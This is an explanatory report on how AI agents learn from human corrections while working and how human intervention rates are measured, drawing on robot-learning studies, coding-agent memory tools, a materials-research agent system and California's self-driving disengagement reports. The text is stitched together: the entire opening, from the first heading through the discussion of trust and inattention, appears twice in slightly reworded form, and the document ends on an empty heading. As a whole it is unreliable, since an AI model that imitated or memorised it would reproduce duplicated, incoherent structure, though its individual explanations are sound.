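# How AI agents learn from human corrections at work, and whether they come to need less human intervention

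## What does it mean for an agent to learn from corrections while it works?

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions and carries them out, through a robot's body or through software tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database. When an agent makes a mistake, the person working with it usually corrects it by taking the controls, rewriting the result, stopping the agent, rejecting a step it proposes or answering a question it asks. An intervention is any such act by which a person changes what a working agent does. An agent learns from corrections at work if it keeps something from the intervention and acts differently when a similar situation comes up again. Roboticists study this as interactive imitation learning. Developers of language-model agents, in which a language model like the ones behind ChatGPT decides what to do and which tools to use, more often treat it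 as a form of memory or personalisation.

If agents learn this way, the intervention rate (how much human intervention a given amount of work needs) should fall, and one person could oversee more work. What happens between one mistake and the next determines whether the rate falls and what a fall would mean.

### A bad grasp and a leftover file

Suppose a robot arm making espresso picks up the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, at a slightly wrong angle and can't fit it into the machine. An operator who has been watching takes over by remote control, pulls the portafilter back, grips it properly, slots it in and returns control to the robot. This example comes from *π*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its own system.

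*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that records when a human takes over from a robot. At every time step, it stores the camera images, the arm's position, the action, and whether the robot or the human chose that action. Before retraining, Sirius gives the 15 robot steps just before each takeover a separate label. These steps last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time, so they probably contain whatever prompted the takeover. Sirius then excludes them from training and draws half of its training examples from the steps the operator controlled.

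Retraining changes the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. The policy is a neural network, and retraining adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its output comes closer to the examples. If the learning worked, the arm grips the next portafilter at a workable angle, or detects the bad fit and tries again, and the operator doesn't intervene. In a gear-insertion task that Liu and colleagues ran on a real arm, the operator's share of the working time had fallen greatly by the third round of retraining, and the robot ran alone for most of that time.

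Two seconds may not reach back to the original mistake, though. If the arm carried the badly gripped portafilter for ten seconds before the operator took over, the 15 discarded steps would all come from the failed insertion, and the bad grasp would stay in the training data as acceptable behaviour. A takeover alone doesn't show which earlier action caused the failure, which is known as the credit-assignment problem.

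The second case is probably more familiar. A programmer asks a coding agent for a change, and the agent makes it but leaves its debugging files in the project folder. The programmer writes, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a paraphrased example from one person's history with coding agents. Repeated mistakes like this one prompted the research.

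Here the agent learns by saving text, and the language model's weights don't change. A general memory tool might store that a user wants debugging files deleted before a task ends. TellOnce, the add-on that Zhou and colleagues built, stores a rule along with the circumstances in which it applies (the task may create files) and a test (check the final folder for leftover files). It also has to judge whether the user meant the correction to apply to later tasks. For example, "Add no dependencies, for this refactor only" should not create a lasting rule.

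A week later the programmer asks for something unrelated and doesn't mention files. If the learning worked, the software picks out the clean-up rule as relevant, gives it to the agent, checks the folder before delivery and sends the agent back if a stray file remains. The programmer gets a clean folder without having to repeat the correction. If the learning failed, the correction is still stored, but the agent leaves stray files anyway. Storing a correction is therefore not enough, and the agent has learned only when it behaves differently in the next task. Such failures are common. In a test that Zhou and colleagues drew from real corrections, agents with an off-the-shelf memory tool still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences.

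Robots can also learn from corrections without retraining, as software agents do when they take notes. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) left the robot's network unchanged. The operator takes over and explains why in ordinary words, for instance that the mug should stay upright on its way to the plate. A second model turns the takeover and the explanation into a rule, written as a small program with a condition (the robot is placing the mug) and a penalty (for tilt). The robot's policy then proposes several movements, and the system picks the one with the lowest penalty. Five to eight corrections per task were enough to build these rules. This report uses "learned state" to mean everything an agent keeps from past corrections, whether changed weights, stored memories or rules.

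### Copying a person and learning from results

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a person did in the same situation. It gets a robot surprisingly far, but progress stalls because even a robot that copies well makes small slips. Each slip puts it in a situation slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, where a larger slip is more likely, and the errors compound. More demonstrations of perfect espresso-making don't help much, because the expert never gets into those situations. Corrections are valuable because the person takes over when the robot is already in one. Physical Intelligence gives this as the main reason to coach robots while they work, but notes that the lesson can be no better than the operator's judgment about when to step in and her skill once she does.

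Reinforcement learning does not use an example. The agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores how well things went), and adjusts its policy to collect more total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this reward from the value function, which predicts how much more reward the agent will collect from a given situation if it keeps its current policy. In chess, the reward arrives when the game ends, while a value function estimates the chance of winning from any position.

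The portafilter case lacked a value function. In *π*0.6*, the technical paper behind the company's account, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained one to predict how many steps remain until success, on a scale from −1 (as far from success as possible) to 0 (task complete). If the predictor is good, the value drops at a bad grasp, long before the insertion fails, so the training can mark the grasp as a poor action. Their robot later made espresso for 13 hours straight, but its training mixed operators' corrections with a great deal of unaided practice, so the result can't be attributed to corrections alone.

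### What the agent gets from each kind of intervention

Interventions differ in how much they reveal. Some amount to a lesson and some are closer to a shout.

| Form | What the person does | What the agent can take from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Controls the agent directly for some steps | An example of how to get out of trouble, and the moment at which the person lost confidence | What the agent would have done next |
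| Edit | Changes the agent's result | Two versions of the same work, the later one better | Which of the changes mattered, and why |
| Interruption | Stops the agent | Something was wrong at about this point | What was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Refusal | Turns down a proposed action | This action is unacceptable here | Which action would be acceptable |
| Answer | Replies to the agent's question | A missing fact or decision | Whether it holds for later tasks |
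| Approval | Lets a proposed action go ahead | The person raised no objection | How closely she looked |

An approval doesn't change the agent's course, so strictly it isn't an intervention. But it takes the person's time, so it counts towards the user burden, which is the time and attention she spends watching, answering, correcting and teaching the agent.

The most important distinction in the table is between an edit and an interruption. An edit is a correction because it shows or says what the agent should have done, while an interruption only signals an objection. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction between instructive feedback, from which an agent learns what it did wrong and how to fix it, and evaluative feedback, which only grades its performance. A robot that is repeatedly stopped in the same place will learn to avoid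 it, but not what to do there. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that emergency stops carry too little information to teach an agent its task and can only supplement richer feedback.

Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" more narrowly, for improvements that a person makes after the agent has finished, and they have a good reason. An edited version can be compared with the original line by line, but when an operator takes over from a robot, nobody sees what the robot would have done. The recording doesn't show whether she averted a crash or grabbed the controls half a second before the robot would have recovered by itself.

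*UniIntervene++* (2026), in its review of earlier systems, describes three ways a system can learn from an operator taking over from a robot. The system can copy the operator's actions, treat the timing of the takeover as evidence of how much she trusted the robot, or treat the start of the takeover as a negative reward without copying her actions. The third approach is appealing when the operator's actions are poor examples, and *Q-OIL* (2026) found that operators' corrective actions are frequently suboptimal.

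Explaining a correction in words makes it less ambiguous. When a person silently takes over and steers a mug around a coffee machine, the correction could mean that the mug should stay upright, stay clear of the machine, or approach from the left, so Bahety and colleagues also ask for a spoken reason. The correction to the coding agent is easier to interpret because "clean them before stopping" contains both the complaint and the remedy.

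### The loop, and the three things people want from it

Both cases follow the same cycle. The agent acts, a person corrects it, the system stores the correction and updates the learned state, and the agent acts again. The main difference is how long each cycle takes. Sirius retrains in rounds, and the current policy keeps working while the next one trains. TellOnce can have a new rule ready within the same conversation. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes combining the two speeds. Corrections would first go into a memory that steers the agent within hours and that its owner can wipe. Once enough corrections had accumulated, they would be used to retrain the weights. The proposal leaves the number required to later work.

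People want the agent to learn quickly, need little from its user, and work safely while it learns. These goals conflict, and every system described so far has given up some of one to get more of another.

Liu and colleagues put safety first. They let the human decide when to take over so that the job was guaranteed to get done. The human-robot team completed every task, but the operator had to watch the arm all the time. *UniIntervene++* has a second learning agent decide when to step in and keeps the human as a backstop. This demands less of the human's attention, but the outcome depends on whether the second agent detects trouble. Bahety and colleagues' method needs only a handful of corrections, but each takes more effort because the operator has to explain and classify it.

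The sooner a correction takes effect, the less time anyone has to check whether the system understood it, and the system will apply a misunderstood rule to every later task. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues designed TellOnce to make no active rule from feedback whose meaning or scope is unclear, and to test each automatic check on invented examples before using it. As a result, the user may have to repeat a correction.

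### Why people may step in less often

A falling intervention rate looks like the natural sign that the loop works. It can fall for three quite different reasons: the agent got better, the person trusts it more, or she stopped looking. Roughly, and leaving out needless interventions,

interventions per task = faults per task × share of faults the person sees × share of seen faults she acts on.

A user may step in less often even if the agent commits as many faults as before. Suppose an agent commits 20 faults in 100 tasks, and its user sees all of them and steps in each time. Some months later, she steps in 10 times per 100 tasks. This could be because the agent now commits only 10 faults. It could also be that the agent still commits 20 and she sees them all, but lets half go because she expects the agent to recover or has decided that they don't matter. Or the agent may still commit 20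 while she checks only every other task, in which case 10 faults per 100 tasks reach the customer without anyone knowing.

Trust and inattention can look the same to an observer, and one often leads to the other. I would still distinguish them, because someone who trusts an agent but keeps watching it will find out when that trust was misplaced.

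## What does it mean for an agent to learn from corrections while it works?

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions and carries them out, through a robot's body or through software tools such as a code editor, a browser or a database. When an agent makes a mistake, the person working with it usually corrects it by taking the controls, rewriting the result, stopping the agent, rejecting a step it proposes or answering a question it asks. Any act by which a person changes what a working agent does is an intervention. Learning from corrections at work means that the agent keeps something from the intervention and acts differently when a similar situation comes up again. Roboticists study this as interactive imitation learning. Developers of language-model agents, which use a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT to decide what to do and which tools to use, more often treat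 it as memory or personalisation.

If agents learn this way, the intervention rate (how much human intervention a given amount of work needs) should fall, and one person could supervise more work. Whether it falls, and what a fall would mean, depends on what happens between one mistake and the next.

### A bad grasp and a leftover file

Suppose a robot arm is making espresso. It picks up the portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee, at a slightly wrong angle, carries it to the machine and can't get it to fit. The example comes from *π*0.6* (2025), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes its own system. An operator who has been watching takes over by remote control. She pulls the portafilter back, grips it properly, slots it in and returns control to the robot.

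*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that records when a human takes over from a robot arm. At every time step it stores the camera images, the arm's position, the action, and whether the robot or the human chose that action. Before retraining, Sirius separately labels the 15 robot steps just before each takeover. These steps last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so they probably contain whatever prompted the operator to step in. Training then ignores them and draws half of its examples from the operator's own steps.

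Retraining changes the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it observes. The policy is a neural network, and retraining adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its output comes closer to the examples. If the learning worked, the arm grips the next portafilter at a workable angle, or backs out of a bad fit and tries again, and the operator doesn't touch the controls. In a gear-insertion task that Liu and colleagues ran on a real arm, the operator's share of the working time was much smaller by the third round of retraining, and the robot ran alone for most of that time.

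Discarding only the last two seconds can miss the original mistake, though. If the arm carried the badly gripped portafilter for ten seconds before the operator took over, the 15 discarded steps would all come from the failed insertion, and the bad grasp would stay in the training data as acceptable behaviour. Working out which earlier action caused the failure is called the credit-assignment problem, and a takeover alone doesn't solve it.

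In the second case, which is probably more familiar, a programmer asks a coding agent for a change, and the agent makes it but leaves its debugging files in the project folder. The programmer writes, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) give this example in *TellOnce*, paraphrased from one person's history with coding agents. Repeated mistakes like this one are the reason for their research.

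Here the agent learns by storing text, and the language model's weights don't change. A general memory tool might store that a user likes debugging files removed before a task ends. TellOnce, an add-on that Zhou and colleagues built, stores a rule along with when it applies (the task may create files) and a test (check the final folder for leftover files). It also has to determine whether the user meant the correction to apply to later tasks. For example, it shouldn't store a rule when a user says "For this refactor only, add no dependencies."

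A week later the programmer asks for something unrelated and doesn't mention files. If the learning worked, the software selects the clean-up rule as relevant, gives it to the agent, checks the folder before delivery and sends the agent back if a stray file remains. The programmer gets a clean folder without having to repeat the correction. If stray files are still there at delivery, the agent hasn't learned, even though the correction is stored, because learning means behaving differently in the next task. This failure is common. In a test that Zhou and colleagues drew from real corrections, agents with an off-the-shelf memory tool still violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences.

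Robots can also learn from corrections without retraining. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the robot's network unchanged. A human operator takes over and explains why in ordinary words, for instance that the mug should stay upright on its way to the plate. A second model turns the takeover and the explanation into a small program with a condition (the robot is placing the mug) and a penalty (for tilt). From then on, the robot's policy proposes several movements and the system picks the one with the lowest penalty. Building these rules took five to eight corrections per task. In this report, an agent's *learned state* means everything it keeps from past corrections, whether changed weights, stored memories or rules.

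### Copying a person and learning from results

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what a person did in the same situation. This gets a robot only part of the way, because a robot that copies well still makes small mistakes. Each mistake puts it in a situation slightly unlike anything in the demonstrations, where a larger mistake is more likely, and the errors compound. More demonstrations of perfect espresso-making don't help much, because the expert never ends up in those situations. When a person takes over from a robot that has gone wrong, the correction starts in one of them. Physical Intelligence gives this as the main reason to coach robots while they work, but adds that the lesson is limited by the operator's judgment about when to step in and her skill once she does.

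In reinforcement learning, the agent learns without an example. It acts, receives a reward (a number that scores how well things went), and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this reward from the value function, which predicts how much more reward the agent will collect from a given situation if it keeps its current policy. In chess, the reward arrives when the game ends, while a value function estimates the chance of winning from any position.

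The portafilter case was missing a value function. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the company's account, describes one trained to predict how many steps remain until success, on a scale where 0 means the task is complete and values near −1 mean success is far off. If the predictions are good, the value drops at the bad grasp, long before the insertion fails, and the training can mark that action as poor. The robot trained this way made espresso for 13 hours straight, but its training combined operators' corrections with unaided practice, so the result can't be attributed to corrections alone.

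### What the agent gets from each kind of intervention

Interventions differ in how much they reveal. Some amount to a lesson and some are closer to a shout.

| Form | What the person does | What the agent can take from it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Controls the agent directly for some steps | An example of how to get out of trouble, and the moment at which the person lost confidence | What the agent would have done next |
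| Edit | Changes the agent's result | Two versions of the same work, the later one better | Which of the changes mattered, and why |
| Interruption | Stops the agent | Something was wrong at about this point | What was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Refusal | Turns down a proposed action | This action is unacceptable here | Which action would be acceptable |
| Answer | Replies to the agent's question | A missing fact or decision | Whether it holds for later tasks |
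| Approval | Lets a proposed action go ahead | The person raised no objection | How closely she looked |

An approval doesn't change the agent's course, so strictly speaking it isn't an intervention. But it does add to the user burden, which is the time and attention a person spends watching, answering, correcting and teaching the agent.

The most important distinction in the table is between an edit and an interruption. An edit is a correction, meaning that it shows or says what the agent should have done, while an interruption is only a complaint. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction between instructive feedback, which teaches an agent what it did wrong and how to fix it, and evaluative feedback, which only grades. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that emergency stops carry too little information to teach an agent its task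 and can only supplement richer feedback. A hundred stops at the same spot may train a robot to avoid it, but they don't show the robot what to do there.

Kaufmann and colleagues use "correction" more narrowly, for improvements that a person makes after the agent has finished. They have good reason to, because after an edit both versions exist and one can compare them line by line. When an operator takes over from a robot partway through, nobody sees what the robot would have done. The recording is the same whether she averted a crash or grabbed the controls half a second before the robot would have recovered by itself.

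*UniIntervene++* (2026), in its review of earlier systems, describes three ways a system can learn from a human takeover. It can copy the operator's actions, treat the takeover as evidence of how much the operator trusted the robot, or treat the start of the takeover as a negative reward. The last approach works even when the operator's own actions are far from ideal. In a study of real operators, *Q-OIL* (2026) found that they often are.

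Explaining a correction in words removes some of the doubt about what it means. A silent takeover that steers a mug around a coffee machine could have several reasons, such as keeping the mug upright or keeping clear of the machine, so Bahety and colleagues also ask for a stated reason. The coding agent's correction is easier to interpret because "clean them before stopping" states the remedy.

### The loop, and the three things people want from it

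Both cases follow the same cycle. The agent acts, a person corrects it, the system stores the correction and updates the learned state, and the agent acts again. The cases differ mostly in how long a cycle takes. Sirius retrains in rounds, and the current policy keeps working while the next one trains. TellOnce can have a new rule ready within the same conversation. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes combining the two speeds. Corrections would first go into a memory that steers the agent within hours and that the agent's owner can undo. Once enough corrections had accumulated, the system would use them to retrain the weights. The proposal does not set that number, leaving it to later work.

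People want the loop to teach the agent quickly, require little effort from the user, and keep the work safe while the agent learns. These aims conflict, and each of the systems above gives up some of one to gain more of another.

Liu and colleagues put safety first and let the human decide when to take over, to guarantee that the job got done. The human-robot team did complete every task, but the operator had to watch the arm all the time. *UniIntervene++* lets a second learning agent decide when to step in and keeps the human as a backstop. This demands less of the human's attention but makes the outcome depend on how well the second agent detects trouble. Bahety and colleagues need only a handful of corrections, but each takes more effort because the operator has to explain and classify it.

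The sooner a correction takes effect, the less time there is to check whether the agent understood it, and an agent that misunderstood will keep applying the wrong rule in later tasks. To reduce this risk, Zhou and colleagues' TellOnce makes no active rule from feedback whose meaning or scope is unclear, and it tests each automatic check on invented examples before using it. The drawback is that the user may have to give the same correction twice.

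### Why people may step in less often

A falling intervention rate looks like the natural sign that the loop works. But it can fall because the agent got better, because the person trusts it more, or because she stopped looking. Roughly, and leaving out needless interventions,

interventions per task = faults per task × share of faults the person sees × share of seen faults she acts on.

A user may step in less often even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 tasks, and its user sees them all and steps in each time. Some months later, she steps in only 10 times per 100 tasks. The agent may now make only 10 mistakes. Or it may still make 20, and she sees them all but lets half go because she expects the agent to recover or has decided that they don't matter. It may also still make 20 while she checks only every other task and misses about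 10 of them.

Trust and inattention can look alike to an observer, and one may well lead to the other. The distinction still matters because someone who trusts an agent but keeps watching it will find out when the trust was misplaced.

Liu and colleagues expected operators to intervene differently as the policy changed. They also tested each retrained policy without human help, and its success rate rose over the rounds in all four tasks, which is evidence that the policy itself improved. It is harder to say how much of the fall in human work came from that improvement. Each task had a single operator, and they acknowledge that this person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk may have affected the result. Inattention is a less likely explanation in their experiment, since the set-up required operators to watch constantly, which few offices do.

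In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues had simulated users, programs that stand in for people, correct the agent. They then froze the agent's learned state and counted its violations on new tasks, without further corrections. A simulated user's trust and attention don't change as it works with an agent, so a drop in violations reflects a change in the agent. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how real users' trust and attention develop.

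*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 11 observed anything beyond a single episode. The review treats a person's trust and reliance as something to estimate separately from the AI's competence. Trust grows or erodes with use, and most of these experiments ended before it had much chance to change.

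## How is the rate of human intervention measured?

An intervention rate is the amount of human help divided by the amount of work the agent does, and researchers measure both in several ways. Roboticists usually count time steps, because a robot's log already records who controlled each one. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues divide the steps under human control by all the steps the robot took during training. Software work divides less evenly into steps, since a coding agent may wait twenty minutes for a test to finish and then delete the wrong folder in a second. People who study software agents therefore more often count interventions per task or per session.

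| Measure | Formula | Typical use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step share | human-controlled steps ÷ all steps | Robot-learning studies with takeovers | Time spent watching |
| Share of tasks with help | tasks with at least one intervention ÷ all tasks | Tests of agents on separate, self-contained tasks | Whether a task needed one intervention or ten |
| Interventions per task or session | interventions ÷ tasks or sessions | Studies of AI advisers, field data on coding agents | How long each one took |
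| Human time per hour | minutes of human attention ÷ hours of agent work | Studies of user burden, or of one operator serving several robots | Whether the help did any good |
| Time or distance between interventions | hours or miles of work ÷ interventions | Road tests of self-driving cars | How serious each one was |

The time or distance between interventions is the inverse of the intervention rate, so it can't be calculated when there are no interventions, as when a car drives 10,000 miles without one. If interventions are independent and happen at a steady rate, we can say with 95% confidence only that the car's true rate is below about 3 per 10,000 miles. Researchers who work on robot fleets also use an inverse measure, the amount of robot work done per unit of human effort.

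### Two weeks with the same robot

Suppose a robot does ten 100-step tasks a week. In week 1, its operator takes over twice in each of four tasks, for 5 steps each time. That makes 8 takeovers and 40 human-controlled steps out of 1,000. In week 2, she takes over once in each of six tasks, again for 5 steps each time, which makes 6 takeovers and 30 human-controlled steps.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
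| Step share | 4% | 3% |
| Interventions per task | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Steps between interventions | 125 | 167 |
| Share of tasks with help | 40% | 60% |

The robot's developer can truthfully report a quarter less human help, and an unhappy customer can truthfully reply that more of the jobs now need someone. (With only ten tasks a week, a swing from four to six could also easily be chance.)

Which number matters depends on what takes up the operator's time when she helps. Suppose a step takes one second and the operator works in another room. For each task that needs her, she spends a minute getting her bearings, plus the seconds at the controls. Helping then takes 4 × 60 + 40 = 280 seconds of her time in week 1 and 6 × 60 + 30 = 390 seconds in week 2. Her time per hour of robot work rises from about 17 minutes to about 23, even though she spends less time at the controls. If she had to watch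 the arm throughout, as Liu and colleagues' operators did, the figure would be 60 minutes in both weeks.

The denominator can also mislead. If a robot comes to need 200 steps for a task that used to take 100, the share of steps with human intervention halves even though the robot gets the same amount of help.

### Why the success rate belongs beside it

A low intervention rate doesn't by itself show that a robot performs well, because a robot that nobody helps has a rate of zero. In the experiments in *UniIntervene*, a policy that had learned only from 20 demonstrations per task got no help during training and later succeeded in 54% of its test attempts. With a standard method that combines takeovers with reinforcement learning, a human controlled the robot for 34.3% of the training steps, and the success rate reached 81%.

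A third method, which adds failure prediction and recovery training to the standard one, reduced the human's share of the steps to 24.6%, but success fell from 81% to 77%. Each of the five tasks had 20 test attempts, so the difference is four attempts out of 100 and may be chance. Someone who saw only the intervention rate would have concluded that the robot had improved, but the tests don't show that.

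The proposed system did well on both measures, with humans in control for 14.6% of the steps and a success rate of 88%. But a second learning agent did some of the intervening, so the policy may have needed help just as often and simply received less of it from people. The human intervention rate also covers only training, while the success rate is for the finished robot, so neither shows how much help the finished robot would need at work.

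Interventions that humans initiate and requests for help from agents need to be counted separately, because a low number of requests can be a bad sign. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of software agents in professional programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, includes one mode in which a human expert can take over at will and another in which the agent must ask for help. The agents rarely asked when they were unsure, yet even the best completed only 24.4% of the tasks that called for a full piece of work in one program. Agents have improved since that January preprint, but an agent that doesn't detect its own failures will always look independent if evaluators count only its requests.

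The share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly without help is harder to inflate. In the two-week example, the robot received no help on six tasks in week 1 and four in week 2. If two of the six had failed without anyone noticing, and all four in week 2 had succeeded, the robot would have finished four of its ten tasks correctly by itself in each week.

### What moves the rate besides learning

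Learning from corrections should reduce an agent's faults, but so does a new model. If a vendor replaces the language model behind a coding agent after a user has spent a month correcting the agent, she will see fewer faults whether or not her corrections had any effect.

Easier tasks lower the rate in the same way. In practice, I expect it to be more common for harder tasks to raise the rate, because people give harder work to an agent that has done well. Suppose an agent needs 0.2 interventions per easy task and 1.0 per hard one, and 80% of its tasks are easy. It averages 0.36 interventions per task. If the agent improves until it needs half as much help with each kind of task, and its user responds by making 80% of the tasks hard, the average rises to 0.42.

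The intervention rate can fall even if the agent stays the same, because operators trust it more or because they are tired and miss more faults. Fatigue could also raise the rate if a tired operator finds it easier to finish the job herself than to supervise.

Users also learn how the agent behaves. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) observed this in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, using models that couldn't learn from their users. One model takes a photograph of a skin condition and predicts features that a dermatologist would recognise, such as scale or plaque, then uses those features to predict whether the condition is malignant. A user who disagrees about a feature can move a slider and watch the diagnosis change. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology judged ten images each. In a second experiment, 104 lay people, half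 of whom had the sliders, played blackjack with a similar model that read the cards and suggested moves.

Moving a slider changed the advice only on the current case. Interventions still became rarer over the session, both among the dermatologists and among the blackjack players when the model had read the cards correctly. When it had misread them, the players kept making about two interventions per decision. Furby and colleagues conclude that people first explore how a model reacts and later intervene only where they need to. This fits their classification of the interventions in the blackjack experiment, in which only 83 of 243 looked like straightforward corrections of an error. However, only seven of the twelve dermatologists used the sliders, and in one of their two groups the number of interventions dipped and then recovered.

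If those models had been retraining in the background, an observer could easily have credited them with the decline. The experiment also gives some reason not to assume that a model is serving users well when they don't intervene. When the dermatologists didn't use the sliders, their diagnosis matched the model's 81.8% of the time, although the model was right about only 70% of the images in the study. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign of over-trust. Selection may explain part of the gap, since people use the sliders when an image makes them doubt the model. Those who intervened weren't noticeably more accurate in their final diagnoses, at 78.6% against 78.0%.

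### Designs that isolate the learning

One way to exclude changes in the user is to freeze what the agent has learned and test the agent without the user, as Liu and colleagues did with each retrained policy and Zhou and colleagues did with stored rules. The researchers then compare the result with the agent's result on the same test before any corrections. This gives a success rate or a fault rate, not an intervention rate. An agent could commit half as many faults and still take up as much of its user's time, because the user has to check everything to find the faults that remain.

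When the measurement involves a person, the same operator works through the same set of tasks with an early and a late version of the agent. If she uses the early version first, her own practice will improve the later version's result, so it is better to shuffle the two versions and not tell her which one she is using. Her skill, tiredness and general opinion of robots then affect both results about equally. This method works well for a robot arm, because someone can reset the task by putting a gear back on the table, but less well for programming, because a programmer who has fixed a bug once already knows the fix.

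The remaining option is a comparison group whose agent doesn't learn. Both groups use the same model on similar tasks over the same weeks, and both give corrections, but in one group the software discards them. Then

effect of learning = change in rate with learning − change in rate without learning.

If the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 interventions per task in the group whose agent learns, and from 0.8 to 0.6 in the group whose agent doesn't, learning accounts for a fall of 0.2. That is half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to it. Furby and colleagues' participants show why the rate might fall even when the agent doesn't learn. However, people whose corrections never have any effect may well stop giving them, which would lower the rate in the comparison group and make the benefit of learning look smaller than it is.

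Some studies compare several learning methods but have no control group without learning. *UniIntervene* used the same robot, starting positions and input device for every method, so the methods can be compared fairly on how much work they require from the operator. The experiments can't show how much of any drop in the operator's workload came from earlier corrections, because every method with a human in the loop learned from corrections.

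Any study design that relies on the user's own interventions misses the faults that nobody notices. To estimate how many there are, someone else has to check a random sample of the finished work, including tasks in which the user did not intervene.

### One-time teaching and recurring oversight

Even a well-measured rate lumps together help that the agent should need only once and help that comes round again with every project. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, separate the two as

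H = H_cap + H_run,

where H is all the human intervention in a project, H_cap is the one-time effort of building up the agent's capabilities, and H_run is the oversight that each new run requires.

MatHarness is a group of language-model agents that does computational materials research, from the first idea to a manuscript. In the project that Fei and colleagues report, it spent several weeks simulating how the molecules involved in making methanol move zinc atoms towards or away from the surface of a copper catalyst. It made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times. Four interventions were technical, such as telling the agents which hardware to use for simulations of different sizes and how to avoid killing other users' jobs on shared machines. Each fix became a reusable written procedure, called a skill, and none of the four problems came back during the project. The other 12 interventions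 were the initial objective, two changes of goal and nine approvals at points where the work could have gone in different directions.

If the technical fixes hold and everything else stays the same, the average over *n* projects is 12 + 4/*n* interventions per project. It starts at 16, reaches 13 after four projects and never drops below 12. On these figures, learning could remove at most a quarter of the interventions.

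The answer depends a good deal on what one counts, however. An approval that lets a proposed action go ahead isn't strictly an intervention. Without the nine approvals, seven interventions remain, and four of them are the one-time kind. Sorting the rest also takes judgment. One of the four fixes dealt with a simulation that kept restarting from a damaged file. Fei and colleagues list it among the human corrections but also present it as an example of the system recovering from a failure.

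They expect H_cap to shrink towards zero over later projects. That is plausible, but they report only one project, and a different material or a new computing cluster could bring four new problems. H_run may also be less fixed than the formula suggests. A research group that came to trust the system might drop half the approvals, which would lower the intervention count even if the agents had learned nothing.

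### California's disengagement reports

The most public attempt to track an intervention rate was California's, which ran for over a decade. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars under permit to report each year how far the cars had driven themselves, and when and why someone had switched the automation off. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a switch-off as a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

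Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a figure for each company, but the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the reports for the year to November 2025, warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One company may test on wide suburban roads and another in the centre of San Francisco. One may tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt while another tells them to wait, so the more cautious company would look worse even if their software were identical. The reports also left out simulation, private roads and driving in other states.

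A statewide rate would have covered quite different sets of cars and roads from one year to the next. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), nearly half of the 9 million test miles in that last year had no driver in the car, so nobody on board could take over. For the year before, the local news site SCVNews reported 4,498,066 test miles, down from over 9 million a year earlier.

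Companies had to report disengagements only for cars under a testing permit. Once a company obtained a deployment permit, it could run a commercial service without reporting that service's disengagements. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, by the California State Assembly's count, while all companies' test miles over roughly those three years add up to about 23 million. So most of the driving by the state's leading operator never entered the statistics, and readers couldn't use them to tell whether its cars came to need less help.

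The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and dropped the disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report the times a test driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. They must also report miles travelled, crashes, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. These requirements cover commercial fleets as well as test cars. Companies must report hard braking only during testing, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Anyone who applies to test without a driver must report the past year's system failures to the DMV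 and explain what caused each one. Some of the rules took effect at once and others follow in stages, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The narrower definition removes a lot of noise, but someone still has to decide whether a takeover followed a failure or was a precaution, and that will often be the company. If a driver takes over because a functioning car is about to make a poor decision, the takeover may no longer be counted. Immobilisations can also have little to do with the quality of the software. In 2023 activists stopped cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and in December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars standing at dead traffic lights. A car that stops, gets advice from a remote assistant and then drives on by itself doesn't meet the definition of an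 immobilisation, even though a person helped it.

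## How does a robot learn when a person takes over?

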